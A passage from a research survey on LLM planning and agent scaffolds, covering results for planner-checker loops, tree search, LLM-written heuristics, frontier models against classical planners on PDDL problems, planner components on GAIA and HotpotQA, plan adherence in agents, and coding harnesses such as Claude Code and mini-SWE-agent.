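The loop helped less when the generator was weaker or the puzzle was harder. The smaller model o1-mini went from solving 1 of 110 problems to solving 11. In Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get them permanently stuck, o1-preview improved from 12.7% to 43.6%, at almost five times the cost. A cheap model with many tries can sometimes replace an expensive one. On a set of calendar problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds, while o1-mini solved 94% for $2.70 with a single attempt.

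The checker ensures that every accepted plan is valid, but the model may never produce one. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, add that LLM-Modulo assumes a reliable checker and doesn't explain how to get one when the problem has no formal description.

### The model as a guide for the search

A model can also guide a search by choosing which states to explore, as in Tree of Thoughts. *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with simpler agents, allowing each method at most 20 simulator queries. Each query returned the result of taking a given action in a given state. Such a limit makes sense in robotics, where one query can require a slow calculation of whether an arm can make a movement.

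Their search method, Tree of Interaction, adapts Tree of Thoughts. The model still proposes steps and rates states, but the simulator supplies the state each action leads to. The researchers tested breadth-first and depth-first versions.

The simplest rival, Boomerang, uses no search program. The model writes a whole plan, the simulator runs it until something goes wrong, and the model reads the result and writes a new plan from the start. This is close to an LLM-Modulo loop. The table gives the results on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems.

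| Method | Solved within 20 queries | Model calls per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Interaction, breadth-first | 29% | 39.6 | 32,200 |
| Tree of Interaction, depth-first | 37% | 28.3 | 23,500 |
| ReAct | 52% | 13.7 | 51,300 |
| Classical planner | 63% | none | none |
| Boomerang | 78% | 5.7 | 38,200 |

Boomerang solved more than twice as many problems as either tree search, with far fewer calls but more tokens. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. In Tree of Interaction, the model rates each state without seeing the earlier attempts, so it can keep choosing among states in the same dead end. Boomerang shows the model what went wrong, and the model can then change the whole plan. On longer problems, though, it often repeated plans that had already failed.

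The classical planner's 63% reflects the limit of 20 queries. With an ordinary time limit, a planner can examine a very large number of states, and Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in the PlanBench tests.

The researchers also changed how a prompt for writing a whole plan in one go presented the actions, and one version restated the goal repeatedly. With these changes, a single answer with no feedback beat ReAct by 12.3% to 14.8%. ReAct solved 52%, so the single answers solved somewhere between 58% and 67%, depending on whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. Either way, one model call with a better prompt beat both versions of the tree search.

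### Writing the search once

Calling the model at every state takes a lot of compute, and the model can get the result of a move wrong. Thought of Search avoids both problems. Katz and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two short Python functions, one that lists every state reachable in one move and one that tests whether a state meets the goal. An ordinary search program then uses these functions without calling the model again.

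On the Game of 24, GPT-4 needed 2.2 exchanges on average to write both functions correctly. The search then solved 1,361 of the 1,362 puzzles on the website that Tree of Thoughts took its puzzles from, and correctly found that the other one had no solution. The whole set took 1.9 to 6.8 seconds, depending on the code, about as long as a single GPT-4 answer. Tree of Thoughts makes many model calls for every puzzle and still fails to solve some.

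A person still had to read the code and point out errors. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2025) replaced that person with automatic tests and sent the error messages back to the model. They report 100% accuracy on every domain they tried, with models of various sizes.

Exploring every state works for small puzzles, but larger problems need a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had models write heuristics as Python code. For each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a model wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training problems. This is best-of-n applied to code, and the number of model calls doesn't grow with the number of problems solved afterwards.

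A simple planner solved 373 of 720 much larger test problems with heuristics written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic, and 120 with no heuristic. Generating all 200 candidate heuristics with R1 cost about $6. A bad heuristic can only slow the search, because any plan the planner finds is valid.

### The argument that models can't plan alone

Kambhampati's group has long argued that ordinary language models can't plan by themselves but can be useful in a system with a reliable checker. The group holds that these models work by "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles their training data, which can look like planning when the problem and its vocabulary are familiar. Planning requires working out how each action changes the state, which doesn't depend on what the actions are called.

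The Mystery problems are the group's main evidence. Fast Downward solves them as quickly as the originals, while ordinary models solved almost none of them and did badly even with a key to the names. Earlier models also almost never recognised an impossible problem. Valmeekam and colleagues dismiss much of the evidence for planning abilities because it comes from household domains such as ALFWorld, which often need few steps and mix planning with reacting to what happens. The group described o1 differently, as an "approximate reasoner", but still objected to its cost and lack of guarantees.

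*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) disputes how much help a model needs. It extends the Algorithm of Thoughts prompt, which shows the model worked examples of a search, and reports that the extended prompt alone beat both earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks such as Blocksworld. If this result holds, models failed earlier partly because their prompts included no examples of a search.

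Others question whether models always depend on familiar names. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), the model writes one program per domain that chooses the next action in any state. The surrounding code allows only legal actions, so every plan that reaches the goal is valid. The models sometimes wrote better programs when the PDDL files contained meaningless symbols, such as "p2 o1 o3" for "at dog kitchen". That is hard to explain if models only recall solutions through familiar words.

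Small models still show the weakness that Kambhampati's group described. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 open models on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single actions, such as whether an action is legal and what it changes, but barely improved answers about the problem as a whole, such as which states are reachable.

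Huang and colleagues also gave the models a search scaffold, with files for the states still to explore, the states visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers. Eight models could run it properly, and seven of those were no more accurate overall with it than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### 360 new competition problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is the most direct test of the claim that models can't plan alone. Its current version includes a model from 2026. The researchers used the same eight competition domains as in their work on heuristics, and generated 45 new problems for each so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's standard set.

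Every model received the same prompt:

- a short instruction to act as an expert in planning and return a plan;
- the domain file and the problem file in PDDL;
- a problem with its plan from each of two other domains, one about carrying balls between rooms and one about deliveries;
- a checklist, for example that every action must be legal when the plan reaches it.

The models had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL, an established plan checker, verified each plan. The three classical planners each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Two of them, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks of the 2023 competition. In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced all names with random strings, which does not affect a planner.

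| Solver | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Because the prompt was the same throughout, the rise from 0 to 245 comes from the models. The prompt's examples came from other domains, unlike the matching examples that ALFWorld agents copied, so they showed the format of a plan but not how to solve the problem.

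Some of these plans had more than 200 actions, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. A single illegal action makes a plan invalid, so a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each action right would complete only 13% of 200-action plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the shortcut of putting every block on the table first.

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is 11 problems out of 360, which is small enough to be chance. The results for each domain show that the two kinds of solver succeed on different problems. The planner column in the table lists the best result among the three planners in each domain.

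| Domain (45 problems each) | Best planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (vehicles collecting samples) | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 |
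| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 253 | 245 | 231 |

Running all three planners on every problem would solve at least 253, more than Gemini, and would still take little compute. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well where the same sequence of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. The planners kept a clear lead in Rovers and Sokoban. Using whichever solver is stronger in each domain would solve at least 282 problems.

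### How much the names still matter

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised, a drop of 5.7%. GPT-5's score fell by 25.9% and DeepSeek-R1's by 40.8%. In 2024, almost every model failed on problems disguised this way. Gemini also reasoned for longer on the disguised problems, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini may still have drawn on solutions from its training for some problems, because its written reasoning shows that it consistently identified four of the disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. It never identified the other four, Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner, but lost only seven of 141 problems in those domains, so recognition doesn't explain most of its success.

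Some models still do worse when the names in a problem are changed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld problems without changing the solutions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40.0% with every name replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more badly formatted and illegal actions.

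These results show that the strongest reasoning models can plan alone, contrary to the general claim that language models can't. The study doesn't include any model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later ones probably do better. The claim still describes the ordinary models of 2024 well, and small models today are likely to have similar trouble.

### What a planner still offers

A strong reasoning model given a single prompt now solves about as many of these problems as a competition-winning planner, but the planner needs far less computing power. It runs on one processor core, and when it can solve a problem, it typically does so within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

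The missing guarantee matters less than it might seem, because plans for problems written in PDDL can be checked exactly. A user can discard a model's invalid plans, as Corrêa and colleagues did, and give those problems to a planner. But a plan checker can't confirm a model's claim that no plan exists. On the small Blocksworld problems with random names, o1-preview wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Given enough time, a planner that searches every reachable state can prove that no plan exists. Some planners can also guarantee the shortest plan, which the frontier study didn't require.

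A model that writes code for a planner can combine its own flexibility with the planner's speed. DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of the 360 problems when it wrote plans directly. It solved 52% when it wrote heuristics for a planner, on a different set of 720 problems of similar size from the same domains, so the gap is approximate. Once written, the heuristics need no further model calls.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), models wrote programs meant to solve every problem in a domain, along with proofs that they do. The proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The models succeeded in 12 of 13 common benchmark domains. A program with such a proof offers the same guarantee as a planner without searching on each new problem.

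These guarantees apply only to the problem as formally described. The frontier models also had that description in their prompts, so their scores don't show how well they plan from an informal request. For tasks that involve an airline's refund rules or a website's behaviour, a person or a model would first have to write a formal description, and any mistake in it would carry over into the plans.

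## Questions answered with tools: adding a planner to a single agent

An agent that answers a question from the web can't know what its first search will return, so any plan it writes in advance contains guesses. A Blocksworld plan can be complete before the first move because the rules state exactly what each action does. Many agent designs still add a planner for web questions. Two controlled experiments from 2026 tested what the planner adds, and their results appear to conflict.

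### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for testing general assistants, at three levels of difficulty. Answering one can require web browsing, reading an attached file and several steps of reasoning. Each answer is a short fact, such as a name, number or date, that a program can check. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from Levels 1 and 2, registering the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data.

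- ReAct is the standard loop, in the version that comes with the testing software. It has a command line, Python and a web browser that it operates page by page.
- In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a planner without tools writes a short list of next steps. An actor with tools carries them out and submits an answer. A rater then decides whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If it isn't, the rater gives a reason and the planner revises the plan.
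- In the planner-executor scaffold, a planner without tools writes one detailed plan, which also restates the required answer format. A fresh model call then reads the plan and carries it out. Nothing checks the answer or revises the plan.

Within each scaffold, the same model filled every role. Starace tested three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from smallest to largest), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, with three attempts per question. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct, with crashed runs counted as wrong. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds.

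| Level | Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap | Gap without runs lost to a software error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 23 | 25 |
| 1 | Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 | Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 76.1 | 70.4 | 13 | 3 |
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20 | 26 |
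| 2 | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14 | 28 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

Starace's main result is that changing only the scaffold raised Opus's Level 2 score by 28 points, from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. This comparison excludes runs that crashed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library couldn't read. The error ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two scaffolds that have a planner.

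At Level 2, Opus with a planner, actor and rater answered correctly in 180 of 258 attempts and lost another 43 to the error. Its accuracy is 84% without those 43 attempts. Counting them as wrong lowers it to 70% and halves the gap to 14 points. The true effect probably lies between the two. The error occurred after the program had trimmed earlier web addresses from a conversation, which happens in long runs. The lost attempts were therefore probably on harder questions than average, so leaving them out overstates the accuracy of the scaffolds with a planner.

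### The four hypotheses

Starace had made four predictions:

- The choice of scaffold would change at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more. It did, but the clearest case was a loss. Haiku scored 46% with ReAct and 23% with the planner-executor scaffold.
- Stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The effect of the scaffold did differ between models by more than chance, but not in this order. Without the lost runs, the gap for the Claude models shrank with capability at Level 1 (25, 13 and 3 points) but not at Level 2 (26, 22 and 28).
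- The planner-actor-rater scaffold would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. No model gained reliably at Level 1. At Level 2, with crashed runs counted as wrong, Opus gained 14 points and Haiku 11. Sonnet's 10 points were at the edge of what chance could produce, and the gains for Gemini (6) and GPT-5.5 (2) were well within it.
- The planner-executor scaffold would help most on questions with an attached document. One of ten combinations of model and level supported this, and the support vanished without the lost runs. This test covered only 16 questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 with ReAct had already answered all of those at Level 2.

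Starace concludes that the effect of a scaffold won't necessarily shrink as models improve, because Opus gained most from added structure on the harder questions. But if crashed runs count as wrong, the three Claude models gained about equally from the planner, actor and rater (10 to 14 points), so the evidence that the strongest model gains most is weak.

### Different tools, and no reasoning

The ReAct agent had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which is a more serious problem than the crashes. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but ReAct operated a browser page by page, while the other two had a text editor and a web search tool, usually the model provider's own. They also had new prompts, while ReAct kept its default one. Every comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the planner, the tools and the prompts. On WebArena, AgentOccam's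 shorter list of actions raised scores by more than 11 points, so a change of tools could account for gains of this size.

Replacing the browser with each provider's own search tool could also explain why the Claude models gained more than the others, since Anthropic's tool may have improved on the browser more than the other providers' tools did.

The two scaffolds with a planner had identical tools, so tools can't explain the differences between them. With crashed runs counted as wrong, they differed reliably in three of ten cases. Haiku scored higher with the rater, by 23 points at Level 1 and 20 at Level 2, while Gemini scored 11 points higher without it at Level 2. These results show the effect of a rater and a revised plan. To measure the effect of having a plan at all, Starace would have needed a single agent with the same search tool and no plan.

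Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, because the cost of reasoning had been unpredictable in pilot runs. A planner would probably add less with reasoning on, since OpenAI recommends its planning instruction for GPT-5.1 only when the model doesn't reason.

*KAIJU* (2026) makes a closer comparison by running a planning agent and a ReAct agent through the same system. The planning agent lays out its tool calls as a graph and can gather several pieces of information in parallel. Both agents used GPT-4.1 on 127 text-only GAIA questions. The planning agent answered about 20 correctly and ReAct about 16. Each agent led by one question on one of the two easier levels. On the 19 hardest questions, the planning agent answered four and ReAct none, a difference that could be due to chance. Most failures were in the answer format, because the system wrote explanations where GAIA expects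 a bare fact. A better instruction about the format would probably have raised both scores by more than the difference between them.

### Cost and recovery from errors

In Starace's experiment, the scaffolds with a planner made fewer tool calls and took less time than ReAct. Averaged over the five models at Level 2, ReAct made 22.0 tool calls per attempt and took 151 seconds. The planner-actor-rater scaffold made 8.8 calls in 115 seconds, and the planner-executor scaffold made 6.4 in 93 seconds. Tools may also explain much of this difference, since an agent with a browser needs a separate call for each page it opens, while one search can return several results.

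The next table gives the cost per correct answer at Level 2, including the money spent on runs that failed.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.49 | $0.41 | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.51 | $0.51 | $0.29 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $0.83 | $0.65 | $0.52 |
| Opus 4.7 | $0.57 | $0.86 | $0.73 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $0.82 | $1.20 | $1.01 |

Gemini with the planner-executor scaffold was the cheapest and most accurate combination at Level 2. Unlike the gains from tree search, its 17-point lead over ReAct can't come from extra computation, because it cost less. Opus and Sonnet cost more per correct answer with a planner, but excluding the lost runs brings those costs down to about the level of ReAct. Haiku's cheapest scaffold was also its least accurate, so cost per correct answer alone would be a poor reason to choose it.

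Starace also measured recovery, the share of runs with at least one tool error that still ended in a correct answer. At Level 2 it averaged 38% for ReAct, 57% with the planner, actor and rater, and 51% with the planner and executor. These averages weight each model equally, and the 57% includes a 100% for Haiku from a single run. Without that run, the average falls to 43%, close to ReAct's. GPT-5.5, which accounts for more than half the errors in the scaffolds with a planner, recovered 65% of the time with ReAct, 66% with the planner, actor and rater, and 75% with the planner and executor. The planner-executor scaffold plausibly has a small advantage, but the tools differed here too, so agents had to recover from different kinds of error.

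### Five components in every combination

A cleaner way to measure a component is to switch it on and off while everything else stays the same. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with five components, which gives $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Each component was a short block of text in the prompt:

- Planning told the model to think, before each action, about what information it still needed, the most efficient way to find it and how the facts so far connected.
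- Tool use described commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- Memory told the model to keep track of confirmed facts and missing ones.
- Structured reasoning prescribed a layout for each step, from the evidence to the next action.
- Reflection asked the model, after each result, whether it had learned something useful.

"Planning" here was only an instruction to break the task down. It involved no separate call and no separate planner.

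The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 GSM8K problems. The agent could take at most four steps. Liu scored the HotpotQA answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The 16 combinations with tool use scored between 0.142 and 0.284, and the 16 without it scored between 0 and 0.099.

Liu condensed the 32 scores into Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the score when a developer adds it, taken over every order in which the five components could go in. For planning on HotpotQA, it comes to

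$$\phi_{\text{planning}} = \frac{-0.037 - 0.058 - 0.032 - 0.017 - 0.003}{5} = -0.029.$$

The first number is the change from adding planning to a prompt with no other component, which lowered the score from 0.047 to 0.010. The second is the average change when the prompt already had one other component. Adding planning to tool use, for example, lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.204. The remaining numbers are for prompts with two, three and four other components. Planning lowered the score in 15 of the 16 comparisons behind this line.

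| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, tool use accounts for 70% of the sum of the five absolute values. Part of that share is unrelated to searching, because the tool block also contained the command for submitting an answer. An agent without the block had no proper way to submit one.

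Planning did the most harm on GSM8K, where adding the planning instruction to the other four components cut the share of problems solved from 42% to 24%.

### The full set against the best subset

In all six combinations of model and benchmark that Liu tested, the agent with all five components did no better than the best agent with fewer. Llama 3.1 8B did best on HotpotQA with tool use alone, and on GSM8K with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection (43%).

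Part of this pattern comes from the method, because even if all 32 combinations were equally good, the highest-scoring of the other 31 would almost always beat the full set by chance on 100 questions. Better evidence comes from a repeat of the HotpotQA experiment with ten random seeds. Tool use alone averaged 0.233 and the full set 0.177, and tool use alone scored higher with eight of the ten seeds. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

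Liu argues that the extra components do harm through their content rather than by lengthening the prompt, because prompts with meaningless padding scored far lower than prompts with real components. But the padded prompts scored about 0.03, about the same as prompts without tools, so the padding probably replaced the tool block as well. Testing the effect of length would require adding padding to a prompt that keeps the tools.

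The model could write at most 256 tokens per step, which may explain some of the damage. Considering the planning instruction's three questions before every action uses up part of that allowance, and with only four steps there is little to plan.

The harm was smaller in the larger model. The best combination beat the full set by 32% with Llama 3.1 8B and by 19% with the 70B version, but Liu ran the 70B version with only one seed, so the 19% difference could be chance. Adding planning to the eight combinations that already had tools lowered the 70B model's F1 by 0.018 on average, about half the loss in the 8B model.

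With Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect disappeared. Liu tried eight combinations, and all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, with tool use alone at 0.396 and the full set at 0.398. Liu also reports that memory lowered one combination by 5%, which doesn't fit within that range. One run of 100 questions could miss an effect of a few points in either direction, but there is no sign that the extra instructions helped.

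### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Most of the models Starace tested did better in a scaffold with a planner, while Liu found that adding a planning component hurt small models and made no difference to a stronger one. But Starace's planner was a separate model call, and Liu's was a paragraph in the prompt.

The tasks and models also differed. Four steps with a Wikipedia search leave little to organise, whereas ReAct averaged 22 tool calls on a Level 2 GAIA question. Most of Liu's evidence comes from small open models, while Starace used much stronger ones.

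But both experiments included Claude Haiku 4.5, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. Liu's extra instructions left Haiku's score unchanged. In Starace's experiment, the planner-executor scaffold halved its Level 1 score, while the scaffold with a rater left that score unchanged and raised its Level 2 score by 11 points. As an executor, Haiku made 4.2 tool calls per Level 1 question, compared with 22.6 with ReAct. It may have answered too early, with no rater to make it continue. If so, its results depended less on having a plan than on what happened after planning.

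The conflict is also smaller than it looks because Starace never measured a planner alone.

### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026) tested directly whether it matters how a plan reaches the agent. The researchers kept the model, the tools and the step limit fixed and compared no plan, a plan as text and an enforced plan. The model first declared one of four planning modes:

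- Predefined: write a fixed list of steps and follow it without changes.
- Sequential: carry out one step, look at the result and revise the rest of the plan.
- Hierarchical: divide the task into subgoals and hand them to separate workers.
- Search: write up to four alternative plans, carry out each from a fresh start and let a judge pick one run.

The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebArena, SWE-bench Verified and Mind2Web, a benchmark of multi-step tasks on many websites. Three open models from 2026 ran every condition with three random seeds.

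When the plan existed only as text, agents often drifted from it. A rule-based checker tested whether every step of the plan appeared, in order, among the agent's actions. Depending on the model, this was true of 22–27% of ALFWorld runs, 28–45% of Mind2Web runs, 12–25% of SWE-bench runs and 42–68% of WebArena runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of those with six or seven.

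These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the checker agreed with them about as often. Leaving a plan can also be the right decision. If the plan is to look for a tomato in the fridge and the agent finds one on the counter first, it should skip the fridge.

The table below shows the percentage of tasks solved by two of the models. In the third results column, the agent without a plan ran three times, and the judge from the search mode picked one run.

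| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as text | No plan, three runs and a judge | Best enforced mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.4 | 79.6 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.4 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
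| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 47.2 | 45.2 | 58.0 (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 33.8 | 38.6 | 57.7 (search) |

Putting a plan in the prompt had little effect on success rates. It raised them in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered them in the other six, with changes from −2.4 to +4.4 points. This agrees with Liu's result for Claude Haiku 4.5, though the tasks here were longer and the prompt contained a written plan instead of an instruction to plan.

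Enforced plans did much better in the last column, but the researchers chose the best of four modes for that column after seeing the results. Enforcement alone didn't reliably help. On WebArena, DeepSeek solved 45.5% of tasks with no plan, 37.2% when a program held it to a fixed plan and 38.9% with the sequential mode.

The search mode carried out 3.35 plans per task on average, so some of its advantage is best-of-n, which the control with three runs and a judge measures. On SWE-bench, the control slightly beat the search mode for both models and came within about three points of the hierarchical mode. On ALFWorld and WebArena, the search mode led the control by 13 to 39 points, so starting each attempt from a different plan probably helped there beyond the extra tries.

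The ALFWorld gains would probably be smaller against a good baseline. The agents could take only 24 steps, about half the usual limit, and the agent without a plan scored 44%, far below the 76% that the older GPT-4o reached with one worked example.

Plans that looked better didn't succeed more often either. A language model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. Among DeepSeek's enforced modes, sequential planning got the highest grade, 2.84, and solved about 64% of the tasks, while search got the lowest, 2.53, and solved 91%. Within each mode, the grade was almost unrelated to whether the task succeeded.

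*Prefix Executability* (2026) also reports plan quality separately from task success. With GPT-5.4 on the tool-use benchmark Tool-Sandbox, an agent that received its plan as an explicit control signal had the highest success rate, 69%. Checking the plan before execution raised the paper's summary measure of executability from 0.52 to 0.95, but didn't increase final success above 69%.

Models were also poor at choosing a planning mode. Shuffling each model's choices at random among the tasks made no reliable difference on any benchmark. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek solved 72.1% of the tasks when it chose the mode itself, 74.5% with its choices shuffled, and 91.8% when the program always used search. Picking the best of the four modes for each task in hindsight would have reached 95.3%. Running search three times and counting any success reached 97.8%, so even perfect choices would have helped no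 more than retrying one good mode.

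## Coding agents: minimal loops against full products

Programmers use elaborate scaffolds every day in products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Coding results are also easy to check, because a program can run tests the agent hasn't seen. Several groups have therefore run the same models both in these products and in a very small loop.

### One command line

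The minimal loop is usually mini-SWE-agent, a ReAct loop with a short prompt and a single tool, the command line. To fix a bug, the model might search the code for a function name, print the file, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit the file and run the script again. The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models rather than whole systems.

Claude Code and OpenCode also run a loop, but they add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, long system prompts, and automatic compaction, which shortens the history when it grows too long (Liu and Han, 2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*). Mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so a run ends when the history no longer fits in the context window, the most text the model can read at once. The system prompt and tool descriptions, which the model rereads at every step, take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode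 and 16,600 in Claude Code.

Claude Code can also start subagents, which are separate agents with their own history, to search the code or plan the next steps. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, both Claude Code and Codex prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Codex is otherwise close to a ReAct loop with a better file editor.

### Repairing code and building it from scratch

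In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on ten open models, five from Qwen and five from DeepSeek. One of their three benchmarks was SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified in which a fix often spans several files. They used 300 of its 731 problems.

With Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, OpenCode solved 6.00 percentage points more problems than mini-SWE-agent. The gap narrowed as the models improved, to 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max, or eight of 300 problems. Qwen3.7-Max read about twice as many prompt tokens per problem in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent.

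The DeepSeek models did not follow this pattern. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't use a complex scaffold and a strong one doesn't need it. This is plausible, but five models are a small sample for showing that the benefit peaks in the middle.

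Two other benchmarks showed the opposite trend. In ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code, and it can run the original to see how it behaves. On 70 of these tasks, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. GitTaskBench asks agents to do practical jobs using an existing code repository. On this benchmark, OpenCode helped Qwen3.6-Max, DeepSeek-V3.1 and stronger models, but not weaker ones.

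Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between the tasks. Fixing a bug follows a fairly fixed routine and changes little code, and developers may have trained recent models on such tasks. Building a program requires far more organisation, and a weak model may not be able to use the extra tools well enough to benefit.

### Which parts of the scaffold helped

To find out where the gains came from, Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with parts that they could switch on separately. They tested it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the two strongest models:

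- File tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files.
- Task-specific subagents, which study the original program's behaviour, compare the two programs' outputs and review the work before submission.
- General subagents for the usual stages of software development, such as analysing requirements, designing the architecture and writing tests.
- A to-do list of up to ten items, which the model updates and the program shows to it again.
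- Skills, short written guides on matters such as debugging, which the model can load when it wants them.
- Context compression, which shortens or summarises old parts of the history.

The table gives the change from plain mini-SWE-agent, which scored 42.88 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.14 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Added part | Qwen: score | Qwen: prompt tokens | DeepSeek: score | DeepSeek: prompt tokens |
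|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +8% | +3.54 | +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +7% | +4.46 | −10% |
| General subagents | lower | +10% | lower | +52% |
| To-do list | small gain | +21% | small gain | +4% |
| Skills | small gain | +13% | larger gain than Qwen's | +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −54% | −3.85 | −77% |
| Everything (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +16% | +6.21 | +7% |

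The complete NanoHarness scored 50.25 with Qwen and 51.35 with DeepSeek, compared with 52.33 and 52.76 for Claude Code. OpenCode scored between the two. With a handful of simple parts, NanoHarness achieved about four fifths of Claude Code's gain over mini-SWE-agent.

The to-do list, the part closest to a planner, added little and increased prompt tokens by up to 21%. With Qwen, it also made the model write 40% more.

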